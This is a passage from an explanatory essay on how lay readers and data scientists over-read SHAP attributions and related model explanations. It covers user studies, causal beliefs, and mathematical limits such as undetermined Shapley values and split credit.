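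All nine people read the ranking and the signs on the SHAP chart correctly. Four then used the contributions to predict what would happen if a feature increased, and three used them to decide what Alex should do. Two did both, so five of the nine drew at least one kind of conclusion that the chart doesn't support.

One participant reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so "their values were low and we need to increase them". Neither conclusion follows, because a negative contribution can come from a high value, such as a large debt, and increasing a low value may not help, as in model D above.

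By these counts, the SHAP chart misled fewer people than the curves did. All nine participants judged a feature's importance by the slope or shape of its curve, and one picked out the on-time payment rate because its curve was the steepest. This is the reverse of the mistake people made with the SHAP chart. A curve shows how the prediction would change if the feature's value changed, while a contribution compares the prediction with an average, so a feature with a steep curve can have a contribution of zero.

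Seven participants assumed that the features in the counterfactual mattered most for the original score. But the counterfactual shows the smallest change that would produce a different result, and that change need not involve a feature with a large contribution.

All nine also expected the trends in Alex's curves to hold for other applicants. Chromik and colleagues had earlier found that lay readers generalised in a similar way from the attributions of single predictions to the whole model, and put this down to an illusion of understanding.

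The division into answerable and unanswerable questions is also open to question, because "biggest impact" is answerable from the SHAP chart only if it means the largest contribution. A participant who took it to mean "the feature that would change the score most" would have given the same answer and received credit.

Xuan and colleagues also treat adding up the effects of several features from the curves as a valid way to work out what Alex should change. That works only if the features don't interact. In model A above, a person with two "no" values would see two flat curves, although changing both values takes the output from 0 to 100. The table may therefore omit some over-reading.

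With nine participants, the counts give only a rough idea of how common each mistake is. The wording may also have encouraged participants to answer, since asking whether the score would be "higher or lower" implies that it must be one or the other. The same paper's later experiment let 316 people reply "cannot tell from this explanation" and found the same gap between in-scope and out-of-scope questions.

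### Leaky explanations

In the interviews, participants usually reached their answers by assuming a rule about how the explanation worked and applying it. For example, they assumed that a negative contribution means a value is too low, or that a steep curve means a feature is important. They rarely concluded that the information they needed was missing.

Xuan and colleagues call explanations "leaky" if they invite conclusions the numbers don't support. They borrow the word from software engineering, where an abstraction lets programmers use a component without knowing its inner workings. The abstraction leaks when programmers need to know those workings to understand something that happens.

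A SHAP chart does not show that each contribution is an average over many comparisons with other people's data. Readers can find the feature with the largest contribution without knowing this, but they need to know it to understand why the chart can't be used to work out whether a higher income would help. So a chart that is adequate for one question can be leaky for another, because it leaves out something the reader needs. Xuan and colleagues distinguish leakiness from limited scope, which every explanation has and which does harm only when a reader draws a conclusion outside it without noticing.

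In the second part of the interviews, participants saw all three explanations side by side on a dashboard and went through the four questions again. Together, the three contained everything needed for correct answers, so the dashboard should solve the problem if missing information were its only cause.

Most participants settled on the explanation they found most intuitive and kept using it, instead of choosing the right one for each question. When another explanation appeared to agree, they took this as confirmation. One person had ranked the features by their curves, found a similar ranking on the SHAP chart, and concluded that the curves were a good way to rank features. Another decided from the curves that the number of loans had helped Alex's score, and took that feature's absence from the counterfactual as further proof.

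When explanations seemed to conflict, participants tended to drop the one that confused them. One participant said of the SHAP chart, "it doesn't make sense to me what the decrease and increase are for", and relied on the curves alone.

A chatbot did not solve the problem either. It replied to each question with an explanation that could answer it, but gave no reason why the earlier explanation could not. After reading about feature importance, one participant still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones, an assumption the reply had not addressed.

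The order of the interviews may have made these beliefs harder to correct, because participants had already given their answers aloud and defended them before they saw the dashboard. People who see all three explanations from the start might compare them with a more open mind.

The interviews also don't show how much of the over-reading comes from not knowing how the explanations work. If that is the main cause, people who do know should make fewer mistakes, but none of the nine participants knew how they work. Studies of data scientists partly test this.

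### Data scientists and their tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. They studied two software packages, SHAP and one for generalised additive models. These models add up a separate curve for each feature, so people can inspect them directly. The data scientists trusted both packages too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

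The data scientists' errors differed partly from those in the lay studies. Many of them could not correctly explain the display itself, whereas the nine lay participants read the displayed numbers correctly but then drew wrong conclusions from them. Both kinds of error are about the model or its explanation, and neither involves a claim about causes in the world.

*Explanation Navigator* summarises work by Collaris and colleagues on what data scientists expect from the importance scores for a single prediction. Those expectations did not always match the assumptions behind the methods. It seems that even people who work with models every day may not know what a particular score means.

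Besides explaining single predictions, the SHAP software ranks features for the model as a whole by the average size of their contributions across the training data, ignoring sign. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers about their work, and all ten said they used such rankings. They used them to check models, choose features to investigate and report to colleagues.

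An average attribution can hide large differences between cases. Suppose one feature contributes 10 points for one person in ten and nothing for the others, while a second contributes 0.9 points for everyone. The first ranks higher because its average is 1 point, even though the second contributes more for nine people in ten.

Okeson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that uses US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average contribution but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Working hours had a lower average contribution (0.43, compared with 0.73 for capital gains) but were in the top three for 34% of people. Capital losses ranked eighth by average contribution but second by the range from lowest to highest contribution, because a few people had extremely large losses.

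Seven of the ten developers took part in the main study. They first saw the usual ranking, along with plots of the individual contributions, and explained what they thought the model had learned. Most based their explanations mainly on a few features at the top of the list. They then saw three more rankings: by range, by range without the top and bottom 5%, and by how often a feature was in a person's top three.

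The extra rankings made the developers less certain. One became "a little hesitant" and no longer knew which ranking to trust. Another said the new rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" for the importance of each feature. The plots of individual contributions had contained the information behind the new rankings from the start, but they had not made the developers cautious.

Five of the seven looked for features whose position changed between rankings and tried to find out why. One of them worked out that a few outliers had pushed capital gains into third place. Others looked for agreement, and one developer became more confident that age was the clearest thing the model had learned because it ranked highly on every list. But all four rankings summarise the same SHAP values, so their agreement shows only that age ranks highly whichever summary is used, and it cannot reveal a problem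 with the values.

These results seem to contradict the dashboard interviews, in which additional explanations often strengthened a mistaken belief, but the participants and displays differed. The developers had experience with such tools, and they saw four versions of the same kind of ranking, with notes on how each was calculated and what it was good for. That makes a disagreement easy to notice. The lay participants saw three different kinds of display and had to work out for themselves whether these disagreed.

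Okeson and colleagues did not check whether the developers' accounts of the model were correct, so they can show that the developers became less certain but not that they became more accurate. Every developer saw the single ranking first, and there was no comparison group. Several doubted they would have time to compare rankings in their normal work.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) used observation and interviews to compare 23 novice and expert data scientists. The novices used interpretability tools out of curiosity, while the experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency. Experience may make people more careful, but it may also make them less patient with the kind of checking that exposed the outliers in the census model.

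### From the model to the world

None of the tests and interview questions so far required a claim about causes outside the model. When Xuan and colleagues asked what would happen if a value increased, they meant what the model would then predict. In most cases, they also specified that the other features stayed the same, which excludes any effect one feature may have on another in real life.

The most direct evidence on claims about the world comes from *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a study meant to help designers choose explanations for people without technical knowledge. The researchers interviewed 32 such people in the Vancouver area about four imagined uses of AI: estimating a house price, predicting diabetes risk, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and learning to recognise birds. Participants saw cards with 12 forms of explanation and picked the ones that would help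 with a given goal, such as checking a prediction or reducing their risk of diabetes.

Jin and colleagues report that all participants understood the feature attribution charts intuitively, and that they selected the feature attribution card on 143 of 248 occasions. But some assumed that the attributions were causal or that the features were independent of each other, usually when they wanted to improve the predicted outcome.

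One participant saw that body weight had a higher score than exercise and planned to change what they ate instead of going to the gym every day. They took the scores as a guide to which action works best and treated weight and exercise as separate choices, although exercise can also affect weight. Another compared a high score for blood sugar with a lower one for calorie intake and said, "I would rather just focus on blood sugar". But a model that has the blood sugar reading may rely little on calorie intake, even though eating less would lower the reading.

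Rerunning the model would not correct either mistake, because these participants were making decisions about their bodies rather than the model's inputs.

The study does not show how common such conclusions are. Jin and colleagues write of "some participants" without giving a count, and they did not ask everyone a question designed to reveal causal beliefs. The researchers made up the scores on the cards as placeholders, so there was no real model to check answers against. The setting may also have encouraged causal readings, because participants had to choose cards that would help them lower their risk, which suggests that at least one card could.

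Some people did notice the connections between features. One participant in the same study objected to a curve relating house size to price, because a smaller but newer house could sell for more than a larger old one. Some of the developers Okeson and colleagues interviewed asked for better ways to deal with correlated features and confounding, where a hidden common cause makes it look as if one thing causes another.

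## Why do people turn a list of contributions into a causal story?

A list of contributions does not contain a causal story, so readers who come away with one must have supplied part of it themselves. They can add a lot, and two readers can add different things to the same list.

### Two stories for one chart

In the earlier example, the bank's model gave an applicant a 0.62 probability of repaying her loan, compared with an average of 0.70. Suppose her chart also shows her value for each feature.

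| Feature | Her value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £24,000 | −0.10 |
| Savings | £1,500 | −0.03 |
| Years in current job | 9 | +0.05 |

In the two stories below, the words in ordinary type come from the chart and the words in italics come from the reader. The first reader has monthly bills in mind:

> Her income of £24,000 lowered her score by 0.10, *because it would not cover the repayments*. Her savings of £1,500 lowered it by another 0.03, *because she would have nothing to fall back on in a bad month*. Her nine years in the job raised it by 0.05, *because they show that she is dependable*. *With a pay rise, her score would go up.*

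The second reader is thinking about redundancies:

> Her income of £24,000 lowered her score by 0.10, *because the bank takes low pay as a sign of a declining trade, where people lose their jobs*. Her savings of £1,500 lowered it by another 0.03, *because people in such trades are already living off their savings*. Her nine years in the job raised it by 0.05, *because firms lay off their newest staff first*. *A pay rise would leave her score where it is, since she would still be in the same trade.*

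Both stories contain the same list of numbers and differ only in the italicized text, which implies different effects of a pay rise on her score. Rerunning the model with a higher income would show the actual effect on her score, but not whether people like her default because of low pay or because they lose their jobs.

Both stories use the word "lowered", but even that is true only of an average over other people's incomes, not of any single change to her income.

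### The word "because"

Both readers wrote "because" three times, and the format of the explanation may have encouraged them. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, argue that feature-based explanations carry "the semantics of causal models". Such an explanation takes the form "because X = x, therefore Y = y", which is also how people state causes. This wording makes a complicated algorithm easy to talk about, but it doesn't specify whether the claim is about the algorithm or the world.

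Their example is a model that predicts a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. An explanation shows that being 56 or older contributes to a high predicted risk. This means the value in the age field makes the model return a higher risk, but a reader is likely to conclude that being 56 or older keeps people out of work. In English, "her risk is high because she is 56 or older" can mean either.

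People who know the methods make similar mistakes. Sarpong and Commey list causal statements that they say have appeared in published applied papers. One is that a feature's contribution is how much the prediction would change if the feature went up by one unit. This is generally wrong even for a linear model, where the contribution also depends on how far the feature's value is from its average.

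The argument about grammar is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In a field experiment, Wan and colleagues measured employment counsellors' confidence, but not whether the counsellors took the explanations as claims about the world. Grammar also can't explain every case of over-reading. In the interviews by Xuan and colleagues, all nine participants drew unsupported conclusions about importance from curves, which give no reasons for a prediction.

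### What readers already believe

After each "because", the readers draw on beliefs about money and work that they had before they saw the chart. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews research on how people form such beliefs. People often seem to build a structure of causes and effects from only a few observations, and then use it to interpret new ones. For example, when they learn that an outcome has one plausible cause, they give less weight to other possible causes. Even young children show signs of causal reasoning. So a reader who sees income, savings and years in a job on one chart probably already has views about which affects which.

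Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, tested how such beliefs affect what people see in a scatterplot. To find plots that people could read either as a trend or as separate clusters, they showed 30 candidates to ten people and kept nine for which five people chose the trend and five chose the clusters.

The researchers then gave the same dots different labels. They used ratings from an earlier survey to pick some pairs that people widely regard as cause and effect, such as study time and grades, and others that few people connect causally, such as travel time to school and grades. Some plots also used colour to show a third variable.

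Sixty online participants each saw nine plots and described their main observation in their own words. The table compares plots whose labels included at least one strong causal belief with plots whose labels included none.

| Main observation | Strong causal belief | Weak causal beliefs only |
|---|---|---|
| Causal language | 34% (123 of 360) | under 3% (5 of 180) |
| Focus on the trend | 89% (320 of 360) | 31% (56 of 180) |

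The same set of dots represented engine horsepower and car price in one case, and savings and credit risk in another. One participant wrote that more horsepower "leads to higher car price", while another saw only "maybe a relation" between savings and credit risk.

Participants' beliefs also outweighed the layout of the plots. Three plots had blood pressure on the horizontal axis, where readers usually expect the cause, and alcohol consumption on the vertical axis. All participants who saw them still described alcohol as affecting blood pressure.

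Ten more participants, all familiar with statistical graphs, thought aloud while they looked at the plots. When a pattern fitted their beliefs, they accepted it and added details from their own knowledge. When it didn't fit, they often explained it away. Wang and colleagues call these responses contextualization and rationalization. One participant was shocked that credit risk rose with savings and suggested that people with more savings might make riskier investments. The plot had no variable for investment risk, just as the loan chart has none for a declining trade.

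The experiment used scatterplots, so the percentages don't apply to feature attributions. Some people may also write "leads to" when they mean only that two things rise together. Wang and colleagues call their findings preliminary because the sample was small. But the dots were the same under both kinds of label, so the difference in language must have come from what people believed about the labels.

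### The illusion of explanatory depth

People may not notice that they are filling a gap. Keil (2006) writes in *Explanation and Understanding* that laypeople's explanations are often dramatically incomplete and that the gaps are hard to detect.

Keil and Leonid Rozenblit measured this in 2002, in experiments that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how the item works, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

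In Rozenblit and Keil's studies, participants rated their understanding lower after writing explanations than before. They overestimated their grasp of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

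The drop in ratings may partly reflect a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap in understanding. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know how to connect it, not how radio waves carry the sound. Similarly, a person who can find the largest contribution on a SHAP chart may feel that they understand the model.

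In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the illusion among people using SHAP values. Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending website. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, used seven features to predict each borrower's risk of default.

The website showed 16 loan requests in a table. Red cells marked feature values that raised the predicted risk, and blue cells marked values that lowered it. Participants could point at a cell to see the size of its contribution. They could also load other requests, or make up a request and see what the model predicted for it.

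Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers, all with university degrees, took part on their own. Both groups rated their understanding of the model several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the features and what the model predicts, a 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they also understood the importance of individual values and possible interactions.

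| Stage just completed | Moderated group, mean rating | Crowd workers, mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Studying predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the test questions described a new loan request and asked which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall in. The other two asked which of three requests had the highest or lowest predicted risk. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight, and the crowd workers averaged 2.66. Random guessing would give 1.86, so both groups had learned a little.

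Writing an account of the model significantly lowered the moderated group's ratings, as in the original experiments, but not the crowd workers'. The crowd workers had spent an average of 6.7 minutes on the task, compared with 10.9 for the moderated group. Taking the test didn't significantly lower the ratings in either group. Ratings fell when participants saw how they had done on it, with 45% of the moderated group and 67% of the crowd workers lowering theirs by at least one point. Between exploring the SHAP table and the end of the study, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers lowered their ratings.

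The final drop suggests that many people had overrated themselves, and that most crowd workers didn't realise this until they saw their results. But anyone who learns they got fewer than three of eight questions right has good reason to lower their rating, whether or not they had an illusion about mechanisms. The moderated group's drop after writing is closer to what Rozenblit and Keil found.

SHAP also seems to account for only a small part of the overconfidence. The crowd workers' average was already 4.33 before they saw any contributions, and it rose by 0.42 after they saw the SHAP table. No group went through the whole procedure without SHAP. People may therefore overrate their understanding of any model after watching its predictions for a few minutes.

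The ratings and test scores don't show whether participants believed causal stories, but comments from six people in the moderated group who thought aloud are more direct evidence. Some assumed that a feature's effect always went in the same direction, for example as the number of dependants rose from zero to two. When they found cases that didn't fit, they judged the AI "illogical". When effects contradicted what they believed, they looked for simple patterns to remember. One participant's pattern was that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, even though this made no sense to them. Such patterns could leave out another feature that mattered, such as gender. Six people are too few to show how common this is, but their reactions resemble the rationalizations in the scatterplot study, this time with real SHAP values.

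An explanation in words can make people feel that they understand more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated their understanding and trust higher when a language model explained the charts to them. These ratings don't show whether people understood the AI's decisions any better.

### Looking for reasons and aims

The second loan story attributes a thought to the bank, which "takes low pay as a sign" of something else. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that people understand AI systems through the concepts they use to explain human behaviour.

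A man who robs a bank illustrates these concepts. He believed he needed money because he had an illness to treat. A faulty alarm helped the robbery succeed but did not affect his wish to commit it. People also understand an explanation by comparing the case with another, such as one in which he had not been ill.

A feature attribution identifies inputs that affected the output, which correspond to the illness. It does not show how the model represents those inputs, and it may leave the comparison unclear. Readers may therefore fill in both themselves.

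Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and an explanation that highlights the word "Mexican". One reader may assume the model responds to the country, so that replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" might change the result. Another may assume it responds to the kind of food, so that replacing "Mexican" with "fish" might change it. The highlighted word fits both assumptions, and a reader who picks the wrong one will be surprised by the model's answer to a later review.

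The loan chart has a defined comparison, because SHAP measures each contribution relative to the average prediction. But an applicant who has been refused a loan is more likely to compare herself with a friend who got one, or with herself after a pay rise. The model may also have no internal representation of a declining trade, only a rule that lowers the score when income is below a certain amount.

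Jacovi and colleagues support their argument with earlier research, not an experiment of their own. They cite a 2021 study by Ehsan and colleagues in which both computer science students and people without AI training attributed human-like thinking to AI systems after reading explanations. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in natural language. This suggests that people would be more likely to attribute human-like thinking to a loan system if a paragraph explained its decision than if a bar chart did.

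Looking for someone's reasons sometimes makes sense. The bank's staff chose which features to use and what score an applicant needs, and they presumably had reasons for both. A SHAP chart explains only the model's output, so it can't show those reasons.

### Sensible guesses

A more charitable view is that readers combine the list with what they already know, as people do with any incomplete information. They know, for example, that low income makes loans harder to repay. An applicant who receives a list of factors with a bank's refusal can also reasonably assume that the list is meant to help her decide what to do next.

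Causal thinking can also improve people's judgement. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a well-known problem in which people estimate how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. Many give too little weight to how rare the disease is, but they make this mistake less often when they are told that harmless cysts can cause false positives.

Whether the reader's guess about the model is right depends on how the output responds to the feature. Suppose the applicant's income is lower than any in the background data and has a negative contribution. If the model has no interactions and its output moves in only one direction as income rises, then some higher income must improve her score, because the output at her income is below average.

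The same guess can fail for someone closer to the average, even in such a simple model. Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 2 and 5 equally often, and the model outputs 9, 1 and 0 respectively, so the output always falls as the feature rises. At 2, slightly below the feature's average of 2.33, the output is 1. The average output is 3.33, so the feature's contribution is −2.33. A reader who sees a below-average value with a negative contribution may recommend raising the value, but raising it to 5 would lower the output to 0.

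A reader's guess about the world is right when their causal knowledge is right. Someone who knows that missed meals don't cause diabetes will not be misled by the breakfast example, whatever contribution the chart shows for carbohydrates. But that person would have reached the same conclusion without the chart, so the chart adds no support for it. Background knowledge is also least helpful when a model has learned something unexpected. If a contribution reveals a fault in the model, a reader who finds a plausible story for the contribution will miss the fault.

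Sensible people should also be less confident when they are guessing. In *How causal information affects decisions*, very confident people did better on average than somewhat confident people on questions about managing weight and diabetes. But in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, participants who over-read the bar chart were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. This suggests that many of those who over-read it did not think they were guessing.

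Some participants in the interviews by Xuan and colleagues used rules that would be the same for any feature and did not depend on knowledge of credit. The participant who wanted to increase every feature with a negative contribution was applying a rule about signs. Another assumed that if the counterfactual increased a feature, that feature must have contributed negatively to the original score.

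The two experiments that used real SHAP values, by Wan and colleagues and by Chromik and colleagues, tested confidence and self-rated understanding, but neither measured how often people turn contributions into causal stories. The arguments about grammar and human-like reasons are based on other kinds of evidence. A direct test could show people the same contributions with familiar names, such as "income", or neutral ones, such as "feature A". If readers still recommended increasing feature A because its contribution was negative, their advice could not come from knowing what the feature was.

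## Why does each added feature leave more to guess?

Two readers could find incompatible stories in the bank's chart, even though it had only three features. Many models have far more. A longer list plausibly leaves readers more to guess, but how much more depends on which features one counts.

### Three counts

Hwang and colleagues trained neural networks to detect irregular heartbeats from 278 features. They set SHAP to give a nonzero contribution to only ten features in each explanation, and a reader might look at only the top three. A claim about "more features" could therefore refer to the features the model uses, the ones the explanation shows or the ones the reader looks at.

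Even the number of features depends on how the developer prepares the data. One question about occupation can become twenty yes/no columns, one for each occupation. If SHAP treats every column as a feature, it produces twenty bars for that question. SHAP also fills in the columns separately, so it can create an applicant who has several occupations. Hwang and colleagues avoided this in their main comparisons by running SHAP on the original questions.

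The mathematical argument that longer lists leave more to guess is about the features in the model. A second argument, based on the limits of memory and attention, is about the features on the chart and the ones the reader looks at.

### What the contributions leave open

The Shapley calculation uses the expected output v(S) for every possible set S of known features. With n features there are 2^n sets. The value for the empty set is the baseline, which the chart shows, so 2^n − 1 values remain. The chart supplies n contributions, which leaves

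2^n − n − 1

numbers undetermined. Because of the sum rule, the prediction does not reduce this further.

With two features, one number is missing, and the Shapley formula shows which. Adding and subtracting the two contributions gives

φ₁ + φ₂ = v({1,2}) − v(∅),
φ₁ − φ₂ = v({1}) − v({2}).

Models A and B both had a baseline of 25 and two contributions of 37.5. A reader can work out from these numbers that v({1,2}) is 100 and that v({1}) equals v({2}), but not the value of v({1}), which is 50 in model A and 62.5 in model B.

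| Features | Sets | Contributions | Undetermined numbers | Pairs of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 64 | 6 | 57 | 15 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 16 | 65,519 | 120 |

A seventeenth feature would add one bar to the chart and 65,535 undetermined numbers.

The last column, n(n − 1)/2, matters for causal stories because any two features may interact in the model, and one may affect the other in the world. If a reader decides for each pair whether the first feature affects the second, the second affects the first, or neither, there are 27 possible combinations of answers for three features and more than 14 million for six.

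All these counts are arithmetic, not measurements of people. Nobody works through 14 million diagrams, and most readers probably consider one or two.

The count of undetermined numbers also leaves out some of what readers have to guess. With one feature, the count is zero, but the reader still has to guess how the output changes at other values of that feature, as with models C and D.

Averaging differently would recover little of the missing information. In *What Semivalues Cannot See*, Fried (2026) studies scores, including the Shapley value, that average a player's effects over sets and treat all players alike, but may give more weight to small or large sets. Building on earlier results, Fried shows that all these scores together determine n² − n + 1 numbers for n players. That is all the information for up to three players, but only 241 of 65,535 numbers for sixteen.

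From four players on, whole patterns of interaction can be invisible. One of Fried's examples becomes a model if four independent features are each +1 or −1 equally often and the output is

(a − d) × (b − c).

When all four features are +1, the output, the baseline and every contribution are 0. A model that always outputs 0 has the same chart. Changing any single feature leaves the output at 0, but changing both a and b to −1 raises it to 4, and changing both a and c lowers it to −4. A reader could reasonably conclude from the four zeros that none of the features matters.

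Scores for pairs of features would show this pattern. By Fried's formula, single-feature scores and pair scores under every weighting together determine 58 of the 63 numbers for six features, but only 1,593 of the 65,535 for sixteen.

### How credit gets divided

Suppose a quantity A contributes 12 to a prediction and an independent quantity B contributes 5. A developer then records A in three equivalent columns, and the model uses their average. The prediction stays the same, but A's 12 is now split into 4 for each column, so B ranks first in the attribution chart.

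If the columns are named "annual salary", "monthly pay" and "weekly pay", the reader can see that they belong together and add up their attributions. If the names are database codes, she will probably conclude that B matters most, and she may also invent a separate reason for each of the three columns.

Features also share credit when the output depends on all of them at once, as in model A. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) gives the rule that members of such a group, whatever its size, split the payoff equally. Each share therefore shrinks as the group grows, even though losing any one member still loses the whole payoff.

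The table compares three rules for n yes/no features, where n is at least two. Every feature is "yes" in the case being explained and "no" in the reference case.

| Rule | Contribution of each feature | Loss if one feature becomes "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points only if all are "yes" | 100/n | 100 |
| 100/n points for each "yes" | 100/n | 100/n |
| 100 points if at least one is "yes" | 100/n | 0 |

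All three rules produce the same chart. With two features, a reader who treats the contribution of 50 as the effect of changing a feature is wrong by 50 points under the first rule. With twenty features, the contribution is 5, and the same reading is wrong by 95 points.

### Sixteen squares

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, a paper on programs that learn to play games, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) observe that people form beliefs about Shapley values that go beyond the numbers. They expect these interpretations to "become more challenging and subjective as the number of features increases", but they did not test this conjecture on people.

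In their later paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) interpret sixteen features by calculating three sets of contributions for each position in a game. The first set explains the probability that the program makes a certain move. The second explains the score the program can expect, given how each feature affects its choice of move. The third explains an estimate of that score.

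In a small version of Mastermind, the program has three attempts to guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. Sixteen features describe the board. In the example, the code is AB and the program first guesses AA. The feedback shows that one letter is in the right place, and the program tries BA next.

That clue makes a large positive contribution to the choice of BA and to the expected score, because it narrows down the possible codes. But it makes a large negative contribution to the estimated score, because a clue of one correct letter leaves two possible codes, AB and BA, whereas a clue of zero would have left only BB. The clue is helpful, but less so than a clue of zero would have been. Someone who knows the game can work this out, but someone who sees only the minus sign could conclude that the clue misled the program.

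A causal story is more tempting in Minesweeper. The program opens squares on a four-by-four grid with two hidden mines. Each square is a feature whose value is either "unopened" or the number of mines next to it. In one position, the two unopened squares that hide mines both contribute negatively to the expected score.

The program isn't given the mines' locations, so they can't explain its choices. Beechey and colleagues suggest that information that a square is unopened makes the program more likely to open it, and opening it sets off the mine. To check this, they calculated how much each unopened square contributes to the probability of opening that same square. The contributions were positive, consistent with their explanation.

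The test therefore supported the story, but the story did not follow from the original chart. A negative contribution to the score could also have other causes. For example, the information might draw the program away from a better move elsewhere. The test also shows only that the first step of the mechanism occurs, not how much of the lower score comes from it.

One move earlier, the information that a mined square was unopened also made the program more likely to open it. But Beechey and colleagues found that the square's contribution to the score was not negative, because the same information raised the probability of opening a different square, the best move available, by much more. Finding this required checking how one square affected the choice of another, and doubling the number of squares roughly quadruples the number of such pairs.

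However, a false story can arise with fewer than sixteen features. In the 2023 paper, the researchers also discussed a taxi game with four: the taxi's horizontal and vertical positions, the passenger's location and the destination. They reported that the vertical position contributed more to the score than the horizontal one. Their reason was that a program that knows only its horizontal position may try to pick up the passenger in the wrong place, which loses points.

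In the 2025 paper, they report that they had accidentally swapped the two positions. The horizontal position contributes more in the example they had explained. Their explanation had sounded convincing even though the actual difference ran the other way.

They blame the mistake on looking at only some of the comparisons behind each contribution. With four features, a contribution is an average over eight sets of the other features, and their reason covered only the sets that include the horizontal position. With sixteen features there are 32,768 sets, so any reason that fits in a sentence is likely to cover a much smaller part of the average.

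### Ranks that change by chance

Readers may also explain differences that come from the software's random sampling. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on each case with the same model and compared every pair of runs. The table gives their results for one type of neural network with 100 randomly chosen background rows. The range in the last row also includes a second type of network and another sampling method.

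| Dataset | Features | Runs disagree on the top feature | Runs disagree on the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |
| German Credit | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Arrhythmia | 278 | 36.0% | 78–84% |

The number of features does not explain this pattern, since the top feature changed almost ten times as often with ten features as with sixteen. A more likely explanation is that some models give several features nearly equal contributions, so small fluctuations change their order. The top three features changed most often in the dataset with 278 features, but Hwang and colleagues point out that this dataset also differs from the others in ways other than size.

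More features can add noise when the software samples a fixed number of feature sets. For the two credit datasets that number was 1,024, which covers every possible set drawn from ten features but only one in 64 of those drawn from sixteen. With all the training data as the background, the top three features stopped changing for the diabetes data. For German Credit, they still differed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons when the model was a neural network. The background was the same in every run, so the likely cause is the sampling of sets.

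In the credit refusal where two top-three lists shared no features, the applicant's number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh over five runs. A reader who saw it ranked second might explain why a bank worries about existing credits, and one who saw it ranked eleventh might explain why they hardly matter, but both would be explaining the result of a random draw. Hwang and colleagues did not show the explanations to readers, so how often people do this is unknown.

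### What readers do with a long list

Working memory holds the information people are reasoning with, and psychologists usually estimate its capacity at four to seven separate items. Readers don't have to remember every bar in a chart, because it stays in view, but they need working memory to compare bars and to think about how features affect one another. Three bars form 3 pairs, seven form 21 and sixteen form 120, so as bars are added, even a careful reader has to leave most of the pairs out.

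One shortcut is to rely mainly on the top bars, as most developers in the study by Okeson and colleagues did. This works well when the top features account for most of the difference from the baseline, but they may not.

Suppose a chart explains an applicant's prediction with 30 features and a baseline of 0.70. The three largest contributions are +0.06, −0.05 and +0.04, and each of the other 27 is −0.01. The top three add up to +0.05 and the rest to −0.27, so her prediction is 0.48. A reader who stops after three bars will think she is slightly above the baseline and look for reasons why she did well.

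Another shortcut is to group features into themes, such as "income" or "stability". This fixes the split-credit example, where the credits for A's three columns add up to the original 12. But the sum of the credits in a group does not always equal the credit the group would get as a single feature.

Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament with 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority to pass. Any two parties can pass a vote together and none can pass it alone, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓. Someone who treats A and B as a group by adding their values would give them ⅔. But if A and B merged, the new party would have 98 seats and could pass every vote without C. Its Shapley value would be 1, and C's would be 0.

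Grouping features into themes can also suggest a causal story. A reader who puts savings, years in a job and home ownership under "stability" assumes that the model uses them for the same reason. If one feature contributes +0.05 and another −0.05, they cancel out, and the theme appears not to matter even though both affected the prediction.

### When a long list hides little

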